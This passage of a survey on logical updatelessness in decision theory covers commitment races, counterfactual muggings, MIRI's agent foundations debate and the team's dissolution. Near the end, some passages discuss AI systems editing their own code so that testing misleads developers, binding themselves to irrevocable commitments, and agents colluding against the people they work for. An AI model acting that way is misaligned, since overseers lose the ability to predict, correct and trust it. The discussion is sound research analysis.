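where the last term is the value of the policy of updating. By its own prior, an updateless agent can never do worse than an agent that updates, and if the prior favours responding to evidence, it will respond.

Soto agreed. He had described updateless agents as scared of information only as an illustration, and he accepted that updatelessness is exactly what someone needs to maximise expected value by a given prior. He objected to using that prior to judge the result, as the inequality does. Each agent in the example had an expected gain of 4.5 by its own prior and lost 100. With a wise enough prior, they would have waited, but they had to choose when to stop thinking before they had one.

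Another commenter thought that properly updateless agents would not get into commitment races, because they would not simply give way to whoever committed first. Against a bully, such an agent would fight often enough to make bullying unprofitable. With the payoffs above, if the agent fights with probability r, committing is worth 10 − 110r to the bully. This is negative if r exceeds 1/11, so fighting one time in ten is enough to make committing worse for the bully than settling for 0.

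This is a good policy against a bully that predicts it and cares about the prediction. Soto replied that the other agent might have a different idea of fairness and punish agents that did not share it. The first agent would still have to guess, from its prior, which kind of opponent it would meet. A third commenter concluded that decision theory cannot provide what people want from it once several agents are involved, because game theory problems don't reduce to single-player ones. Soto broadly agreed, but expected practical measures for particular circumstances to help a great deal.

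### Updating on computations but not on observations

A reader of Soto's essay proposed instead that an agent be updateless about what it observes but update fully on what it computes. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and commitment races would end sensibly. Kosoy similarly holds that agents should be updateless about physics but learn about logic.

The compromise handles many of the cases that made updatelessness attractive. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging with a coin, and Alice keeps her low card hidden in Demski and Garrabrant's card game. But the agent does not pay when the mugging depends on a digit of pi, and the paperclip AI keeps control in Dai's bargain over the universe. The proposer accepted such losses because he could not see why muggings on logical facts would be common. If they were, the agent could bind itself beforehand, for example by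 building another agent to play in its place.

Soto objected that the boundary is not sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The proposer answered that an agent with a prior and an observation channel can separate what it receives through the channel from what it calculates itself. A designer could build such an agent, but it would sometimes behave oddly. An agent that reads the digit on a calculator's screen has made an observation, so it still pays Omega. If it then checks the calculation itself, it refuses, although it has learned almost nothing new.

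Soto conceded that nobody is likely to meet a literal counterfactual mugging but thought that bargaining would often have the same structure. The proposer was unconvinced, because Soto's examples seemed to him to show that updatelessness about logic produces terrible decisions, not that anyone needed it. This is a fair reply to the commitment races, but other cases weaken his objection. Alice's reason for hiding her card applies equally to a flaw she has found in a code, and people routinely find such flaws by analysis.

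Agent Simulates Predictor is another such case, because an agent that updates on its calculations finds the second box empty. An AI system with more computing power than its predictor would be in this position. It could avoid this by committing in advance, but only if it foresaw the game and knew enough to choose a good commitment. Counterfactual muggings over digits of pi are probably rare, but the compromise also loses in cases like this one.

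### Paying every week for ever

Later in 2024 Demski tried to show what is wrong with a prior that never changes. In his example, Omega flips a coin once and asks the agent for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have given up the $100 in the present case. A week later Omega returns with the same offer, based on the same coin flip, and says that it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the $100.

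These are Nesov's original stakes, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week under the agent's prior, and an agent using UDT always pays. After two years it has spent more than $10,000 on a possibility it knew from the start was not real. Demski then replaced the coin with a single binary digit of pi. If the agent's prior leaves the digit uncertain, it still pays every week, even though the case it is paying for could never have occurred. Demski expected most people to feel at some point that the agent was wasting its money.

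Several commenters did not share Demski's intuition. One saw no real difference between the weekly visits and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems correct, and anyone who approves of paying once needs a further reason to stop. Demski later admitted that the example mostly persuaded people who already shared his intuition, and he put more weight on another example.

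In this example, the agent's prior includes a planet of lizards who value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy elsewhere agrees with that of an agent that updates. The agent is on Earth and can see that it is, but it scores policies by its prior, so the lizards still count. If their planet has probability ε and the reward is R, the agent refuses an ordinary mugging on Earth when

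$$\varepsilon R > (1-\varepsilon) \cdot 4{,}950$$

A reward of a little under $5 billion is enough at one chance in a million. Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many such planets.

A commenter pointed out that agents that update have a similar problem, since one might avoid apples all its life because it believes a god will reward it after death. Demski agreed but thought the problem was worse for UDT, because an agent that updates can at least dismiss the lizards once it knows it is on Earth. Another commenter suggested that for every planet that rewards some behaviour, there might be another that punishes it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger but doubted that everything would cancel out.

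He considered requiring an agent to learn eventually. If P with the subscript t is the prior updated on everything known at time t, the agent would choose at that time by the older beliefs

$$P_{f(t)}$$

where f grows without limit but may lag far behind t. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and then stops. Demski did not endorse this as a rule of rationality. He used it to show that standard treatments of UDT quietly assume that an agent has learned the right prior for each problem, when UDT may prevent it from doing so.

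Another possibility is to treat the two results of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega comes only five times, the agent has $500, and it chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of its final wealth in the two cases. If it pays k times, the product is

$$(500 - 100k)(500 + 10{,}000k)$$

which is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three. The agent pays twice and then refuses. Soto objected that this does not remove the trade-off, because in each encounter the agent is still either updating or not. Demski was content to get some of each benefit.

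### Revising the prior itself

An agent could correct its original prior instead of updating on what it sees. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) worried that a race might push an early AI system into fixing its policy before it had thought of some relevant possibilities. Their agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility and then judges its commitments by the revised prior.

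This differs from ordinary updating. An agent that has committed to pay in counterfactual mugging may never have imagined No-mega, a being that rewards those who refuse. The agent does not lower the weight on tails when the coin lands heads. When it thinks of No-mega, it asks what probability it should have given No-mega before the toss, and it keeps paying unless that probability is too high. In the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, the proposal's defenders applied this reasoning to a character called Alice, who learns that a predictor may be "Crazy". They thought she should use the prior she should have had, not the one she had when she was less aware.

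They also meant the agent to revise its prior when it finds better principles for choosing one. Demski argued for this with an example. Suppose people want to build an updateless AI system that uses the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the system could find out which is right, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous, people would want it to find out and use only the correct prior. Demski thinks people are in the same position as the system, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

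A commenter replied that ordinary UDT can handle this, because a policy can say "find out which candidate is right, then act on it". Demski agreed that it often can, and used an AI system unsure whether to value puppies or rainbows to show when it cannot. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the system will see evidence of which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The outcome depends on whether each hypothesis cares only about the world in which it is true or about both worlds equally:

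| Policy | Expected value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Expected value if each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows whatever the evidence | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies whatever the evidence | 45 | 90 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of the evidence | 0 | 95 |

The system learns its values from the evidence if each hypothesis counts only its own world, but if both hypotheses count both worlds, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Demski calls hypotheses that also count other worlds nosy neighbours. They are hard to keep out of a broad prior, because a hypothesis about one world can refer to computations that describe another.

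Open-mindedness makes an agent less stable. Soto holds that an agent is completely stable only if it commits to a course of action once and never revises it. An open-minded agent may abandon a plan that its earlier self would have made sacrifices to protect, and an opponent who can choose which possibilities the agent thinks about could exploit this. One defender replied that if the agent has specific grounds for expecting such harm, it can stop revising by following its own procedure. If it has no such grounds, it would be arbitrary to assume that revision will hurt it.

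The proposal also doesn't settle the case of the digit of pi. An agent that calculates that the digit is even had already considered both possibilities, so it has discovered no new one and should go on paying. But if it adopts the principle that a good prior respects all the arithmetic one knows, it should refuse. Soto therefore treats open-minded updatelessness as a family of views that differ in what they allow to change the prior. Demski wanted a general condition for when to revise the prior, but Soto doubted that one exists, because another agent could punish any kind of revision.

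### Wyeth's alternative

Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that UDT takes the demand for consistency too far. Bayesian reasoning makes an agent's beliefs consistent with one another and over time. This does little harm if the agent keeps learning, since agents with reasonable priors tend to end up agreeing. An updateless agent keeps deferring to its early beliefs, so mistakes in them matter much more.

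Wyeth asks how far back an agent should look for commitments to honour, and says the updateless decision theorists he spoke to did not agree. One answer is to look back to before the agent existed, in case someone examined its code when deciding whether to create it. But an agent reasoning from that point would know nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason could tell it. Someone might defend this by imagining agents that compete across every mathematically possible universe. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that those universes are real, and expects agents that care only about our universe to do better in it.

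The other answer is to start soon after the agent comes into existence, when it knows some basic facts. The agent could then apparently make all its commitments immediately. It needs UDT only because it cannot think them all through at once, so Wyeth suspects that the theory is really about limited computing power. Extending the theory to mathematical beliefs seems much worse to him, because an agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever just because it was once wrong about mathematics. He adds, "I just would not build a robot that way." He attributes this extension to Dai's UDT, although Dai left open how the agent's mathematical beliefs change. The criticism applies more clearly to the later proposals for fixed logical priors.

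Wyeth suggests instead using evidential decision theory to choose a policy, or a replacement for oneself, based on everything one currently knows. The resulting agent is known on LessWrong as Son of EDT. It commits to paying if it hears about the mugging before it calculates the digit, but refuses if it hears about the mugging only afterwards, so it fails the puzzle as Nesov posed it. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to expect success only in situations the agent could anticipate.

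Wyeth admits that Son of EDT shares some of UDT's faults. If it can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it may do so while it knows almost nothing. But it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to rewrite itself, and it would then at least use what it had learned. It might also change itself repeatedly until nobody could understand the result, which Benson-Tilsen worried about for agents that keep handing over control. Wyeth hopes that people could still analyse how it behaves on the problems that matter to them. He also does not rule out a carefully built prior that leads the agent to reject nearly all commitments until it is wise enough to make them.

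### Demski's defence of 2026

In 2026, while planning a successor to his tiling theorems, Demski wrote a defence of UDT for friends who did not see its appeal. Some of them thought the two sides were only answering different questions. In their view, UDT identifies the best policy or the best kind of agent to be, but an agent that has already seen the coin should still ask which action is best.

Demski replies that this misdescribes what a decision problem is. If a decision problem consists only of an agent's present beliefs and options, nobody can check whether an agent could ever be in that position. He instead defines it as a function that takes an agent's whole decision procedure and returns the world that results from using it. In one of his examples, Omega shows the agent a small box of money and a large one, both transparent. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent,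 on seeing it full, would leave the small one. An agent that would take both therefore never sees the large box full, which a description of only the moment of choice would not show.

He then requires the agent's beliefs to be calibrated, meaning that after each observation they must match the true conditional probabilities in the worlds that its procedure leads to. Some familiar puzzles fail this requirement for some agents. In the Smoking Lesion, a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, so an agent that follows causal decision theory smokes. If it knows that it always follows that theory, it cannot also believe that its smoking indicates the gene, as smoking does in the general population. Among problems that meet the requirement, UDT achieves the highest average utility, and it pays in counterfactual mugging.

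Demski concedes that this result depends on information that other theories do without. UDT gives the best procedure for each such problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. The problem specifies the agent's beliefs at each choice but not its prior, so the prior must be supplied separately, along with which mathematical truths it already contains. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs, and causal decision theory needs those plus some causal information. He considers this a real disadvantage of UDT. It is minor if one thinks of agents as coming with a prior, but seems serious when an agent's basic concepts change over time. He suggests that an agent might carry its prior along with its current beliefs, which would allow a form of open-minded updatelessness.

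Demski also describes a second kind of calibration that favours updating. It requires an agent that Omega only imagines to allow that it may be imaginary. An agent that seems to see a full box must then consider whether the box is real, and may leave the small box even though it is not updateless. Demski prefers the first kind because it seems more general, but says the two might be equally expressive.

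Demski's last argument is that the parts of an agent normally serve a shared purpose, as a shark's skin helps it swim, so good advice should not set an agent's decisions against each other. Avoiding such conflict does not always require full updatelessness. He sketches a view in which an agent's uncertainty about what it ought to care about divides the possible worlds into groups. The agent must choose a policy such that any alternative that is better for some groups is worse for others.

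If all worlds belong to one group, this is ordinary UDT, and the agent pays Omega because an expected $45 is better than nothing. If heads and tails belong to different groups, an agent that pays loses $10 in one and gains $100 in the other, while an agent that refuses gets nothing in either. Neither policy is better for both groups, so the agent may refuse. It may care only about the real world, in which case how the coin landed is part of what it cares about. A digit of pi could presumably divide the groups in the same way. Demski has not worked out the details, and the view does not specify how finely an agent should divide its worlds.

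## The dispute over relevance to trained systems, 2016–2026

Demski's 2026 defence concerns how an agent ought to choose. People outside MIRI had long asked whether such questions matter for the AI systems that companies build. Developers train these systems by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, without having to write down a prior or a rule for choosing policies. Most of the argument was about MIRI's agent foundations agenda as a whole, and participants seldom mentioned logical updatelessness.

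### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI, was deciding how much to give MIRI and found its research hard to judge. It asked for five of MIRI's best papers or results from the previous 18 months, with some preference for work by newer staff. Of the five, four concerned logical uncertainty, one concerned reflective reasoning (how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own), and none concerned decision theory.

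Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

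The reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on reflective reasoning, whose outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It held the second conclusion especially tentatively. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

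Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It chose to give something partly because the assessment might be wrong. Few people were qualified to make the assessment, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years and mentioned the earlier reservations.

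The review provides little evidence about the quality of MIRI's work on updatelessness, since none of the papers was about it. No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, on which much of that work later depended. The judgement about relevance, however, covered the whole agenda, including decision theory. Developers still build their most capable systems by deep learning, so events have also moved towards the case in which the advisers expected least from the agenda.

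### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, conceded that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic and that two of the papers were not especially compelling on their own. One showed how to respect logical relations between claims, and the other showed how to learn statistical patterns in them. The simple methods for doing each proved incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

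Soares and the advisers agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding. He was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

One adviser expected future agents to reason by heuristics, using logic where it helps, and doubted that problems about proof would affect them. Soares replied that any general AI will have to deal with claims it lacks the computing power to settle. He argued that if its heuristics approximate a method that would fail even when carried out perfectly, they will probably fail too. He used logic because mathematicians already had good logical tools for expressing claims about programs.

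His case for decision theory was more abstract. Let f be a function that takes an AI system's next action, written as a number, and returns how good the universe will be if the system takes it. In principle, the whole problem of AI is to find an input that makes f large. Doing this well requires a theory of logical uncertainty, because nobody can compute f in full. It also requires a decision theory to determine which function correctly expresses "if the system takes that action".

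Soares did not discuss logical updatelessness here, but it fits his description. In the counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, f could give a higher value to paying if it uses the agent's beliefs from before it calculated the digit, and to refusing if it uses the beliefs from afterwards. A better search for the highest value would not help an agent with the wrong function. This makes the problem look fundamental, at least for an agent that searches for the best action by some such function. A trained network might not search this way, or might do so only in some situations.

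Another adviser thought MIRI should worry less about what happens in the limit and more about whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. The adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning. It corrects a flaw in Q-learning, a popular method of training by reward that systematically overestimates how good situations are, and it also improved the performance of deep networks. Soares thought such work was valuable but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

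The criticism applies especially to logical updatelessness, as Demski later found when he had to rely on an inductor's early stages for policy selection.

Soares also explained that MIRI's researchers usually chose problems by imagining trying to design an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. They studied whatever they could not see how to do even with that much computing power. In an email that Soares appended, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote that any technique people could use in a safe AI would probably have a very simple core. He thought the main benefit came from posing problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. For example, he counted Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for making an AI system indifferent to its off switch as progress, even though it failed completely, because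 anyone who knew of it would know that there was a problem to solve.

Work on logical updatelessness does fairly well by Yudkowsky's standard. Garrabrant's hidden-bit example fits in a four-row table and shows precisely what an agent that learns from experience gets wrong. The work offers much less to someone looking for a method to use in a real system.

### Reasons for the work and objections to them

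Defenders of MIRI's agenda gave different accounts of how it would help. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four of these accounts in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, whose title uses MIRI's name for this part of its research. They discuss the agenda as a whole and mention updatelessness only in a quotation from Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI.

On the most modest account, the work has some value but need not rank above other research. Dai had argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems might fail because of flawed decision procedures. Research on logical updatelessness is probably easiest to defend this way. For example, the research has made people aware of commitment races, and designers of AI systems that negotiate with each other could watch for them without knowing what the ideal agent would do.

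Dai also raised the objection that such research might make AI systems more capable sooner, or advance their capabilities faster than people learn to align them, and he gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory. The danger seems small for logical updatelessness because the research has not produced an algorithm that anyone could use to build a more capable system, but that also limits its benefit.

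MIRI's staff more often argued that the work would remove confusion. Bensinger said that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning. Yudkowsky compared trying to align an AI system without such understanding to trying to reach the Moon without calculus or Newton's physics. Soares expected that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first general AI systems better, and that this would help with many kinds of failure, including deception and unstable goals.

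Richard Ngo objected that machine learning research also removes confusion, so MIRI's approach might not be the best way to do it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought there were too many steps between MIRI's kind of theory and a safe system. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of abstraction on it, and imprecise otherwise. Physics supports many levels, but Shah expected MIRI's theories to always be relatively imprecise.

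One difficulty for logical updatelessness is that four conditions must all hold for it to help with a trained system. The system would have to behave much as if it were choosing policies by a prior. It would also have to meet others who respond to what it would have done if a calculation had come out differently. The theory would have to remain roughly correct for a reasoner far from the ideal, and developers would need some way to act on it. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent.

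The two remaining accounts require a precise theory. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict satisfactorily how an AI system x will act. Rice and Manheim distinguish the claims

$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x\, P(x)$$

One claim is that a theory could let people build at least one advanced system they understand. Demski expected this to be possible eventually. Another is that a theory could let people understand any system, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim knew of no researcher at MIRI who argued for this, but John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, was working towards it.

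Someone designing an agent from the ground up has to decide which of the agent's own calculations it may use when choosing a policy, so an answer about logical updatelessness would be directly useful for that work. A theory of updateless agents alone would help less in explaining a wider range of systems, because most of them would not be updateless.

Critics doubted that either kind of theory would help with the AI systems people were going to build. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case no elegant theory would capture them. Dewey pointed to two well-known ideals: Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences by weighing all the programs that could have produced them, and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses it. Neither seemed to him to have been applicable to real AI systems, and he thought a theory from MIRI might also require too many resources to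 apply. A theory for building safe agents from the ground up would also come too late if somebody had already built a powerful agent by other means.

Rice and Manheim did not try to settle the dispute. They reported wide agreement that AI safety needs several lines of research, which justifies some work of this kind but leaves open how much.

### What training would reward

Critics are right that training doesn't necessarily give a system a decision theory its developers chose. But it could give the system a tendency to pay or refuse in problems like counterfactual mugging, and a simple calculation shows how much might depend on the details.

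Suppose developers train a system on a long series of muggings, each over a different digit of pi that the system can calculate. The payment is $10, the prize is $100, and the reward in each round is the money won or lost. If the developers compare whole systems by average reward and keep the best, they will select one that pays, because it averages about $45 a round while one that refuses averages nothing. If they instead adjust a single system after every choice, using only that round's reward, it will learn to refuse, just as Garrabrant's agent in the hidden-bit problem learns to take the larger sum. This is because Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, and in those rounds refusing is always $10 better than paying.

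The puzzle and the rewards are the same in both cases. Developers might choose between the two methods because one was cheaper, without thinking about decision theory. That supports the critics' description of training. It also means a trained system could have a settled response to such problems that nobody intended. Defenders can reasonably say that people should want to know about that response in advance.

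To test whether a finished language model is updateless about computations, experimenters would have to make it calculate the digit itself, and then reward it according to what it does when the calculation gives a different result. If the prompt supplied the digit, the model would have received an observation, and paying would show only the ordinary kind of updatelessness. Experimenters could use a series of digits, as in Demski's 2017 proposal to average over many problems, to avoid supposing that an even digit is odd. Asking the model what it would do would give weaker evidence, because its answer might only reflect what people have written about the puzzle.

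### Whether capable systems would settle the matter themselves

Training might not permanently determine how a system makes decisions. One adviser guessed that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because it expected most self-modifying agents to end up conforming to a good theory of reasoning with limited resources, so it would be safer to start with such a theory. Soares found this fairly plausible but was more concerned about a related problem. Any sufficiently advanced AI system has a reason to correct irrationalities in its own reasoning, even those a safety measure depends on, because they interfere with its goals.

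His point applies to logical updatelessness if updating on computations is a flaw by the system's own standards. Suppose developers rely on their system to refuse losing bargains that depend on digits it has already calculated. Before calculating the digits, the system may expect to gain by committing to such a bargain, and it may do so if it can edit its own code. Its behaviour during testing would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

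Critics can use the same expectation to argue that people need not solve the problem, since a system clever enough to rewrite its decision theory may be clever enough to work out a good one. Some of the people Soto answered in 2024 had argued similarly, setting aside bargaining problems because they expected superintelligences to be updateless. A system that shared its developers' goals would have strong reason to get the answer right, and it could probably do more decision theory in a week than MIRI had done in a decade.

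The best reply is that the system might have to act before it had finished thinking. In the stolen-code case, Soares and Fallenstein showed that a causal agent would repair itself only against predictions made after the repair. Kokotajlo argued that a system in a commitment race might bind itself before it was as wise about commitments as people are. These arguments show that leaving the problem to AI systems carries a risk, but not that people would find a better answer first. Developers might reduce the risk more easily by preventing their systems from making irrevocable commitments.

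Garrabrant's comparison with people who direct an AI system smarter than themselves would matter even if no AI system ever met Omega. It is probably the strongest reason to think the research is relevant to trained systems, since it does not depend on how the stronger reasoner is built. But it is a reason to study delegation, which researchers can do without assuming that the stronger party should ignore what it has computed.

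More recent work on relations between AI agents also draws on MIRI's research. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to study programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is a proof in arithmetic that two FairBots both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, and this conditional is itself provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that both cooperate, so they do.

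Levine thinks such games are a natural model for AI agents that do business with one another, but he warns that agents able to read each other could also collude against the people they work for. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it can prove anything about what the program will do. Levine suggests logical induction as a precise way to assign probabilities in the meantime.

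This makes MIRI's theory of beliefs about computations look more relevant than it did in 2016. The case for logical updatelessness is less direct, since FairBot does not have to ignore anything it has worked out. Still, a company that can run a copy of another company's agent is something like Omega. It could give the copy many versions of a problem and see how the copy responds to each result. Finding out what the copy would do if a particular sum had a different answer would be much harder, as it was for Nesov's Omega.

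### The end of the agent foundations team at MIRI

MIRI gradually moved away from this research. In 2017 it began a separate, more engineering-heavy programme, which became its main focus. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the programme. A summary posted on LessWrong, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, quotes Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the organisation was scaling the programme back and looking for approaches with better odds.

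Soares's verdict was not about agent foundations. The public research that MIRI's leaders found most interesting that year was Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism, both mathematical theories of agents. But according to MIRI (2024), the organisation began to reduce its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023.

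By the spring of 2024, broad public communication and policy change had become MIRI's top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had grown more pessimistic that people would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for long enough to find another way forward. MIRI was still supporting several technical research programmes at that point. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) set out how it planned to argue for shutting down frontier development. At the end of that month, the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers.

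In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Demski wrote that he had lost his job when MIRI eliminated the team as part of its new strategy. He said that engaging with the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had not yet found new funding but was returning to research anyway.

In December 2024 MIRI said it had changed strategy because it had concluded that alignment research, both its own and other people's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". This agrees with the critics' practical complaint that years of work had produced nothing developers could use. It doesn't support their claim that MIRI was studying the wrong questions, because MIRI judged the rest of the field too slow as well. MIRI's questions could still be fundamental, even if they were a poor choice for researchers who thought they had little time.

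### Demski's change of priorities

Demski has since moved closer to what the critics wanted. In a description of his research for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, he says he used to study trust by looking for decision procedures that would be trustworthy in the widest possible range of problems, including by trying to combine Dai's updateless decision theory with learning. He now gives "perfecting decision theory" a lower priority and wants to model something a little closer to what happens in the leading AI laboratories.

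Demski's new model has two inductors, one for human progress and one for AI. Both can update on whatever they compute, so he does not have to find a prior that leaves the right facts open or decide how early an inductor should choose a policy. He can also start from existing results, such as the proof that an inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs. But the human and AI inductors are different reasoners, and the human one needs grounds for trusting conclusions it has not reached itself.

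The model is still far from a neural network. Demski hopes that it will eventually produce advice for engineers, including those who work on language models. He starts with simplifying assumptions to make the argument for trust explicit, and aims to replace them later with more realistic ones. He has not dropped the older subject entirely, because in another version of the description, also for MATS, he prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory and marks this as more important than knowing logical induction. In that version he also describes a more speculative project of guessing what advice a finished theory of trust would give and turning those guesses into machine-learning research that people could do now.
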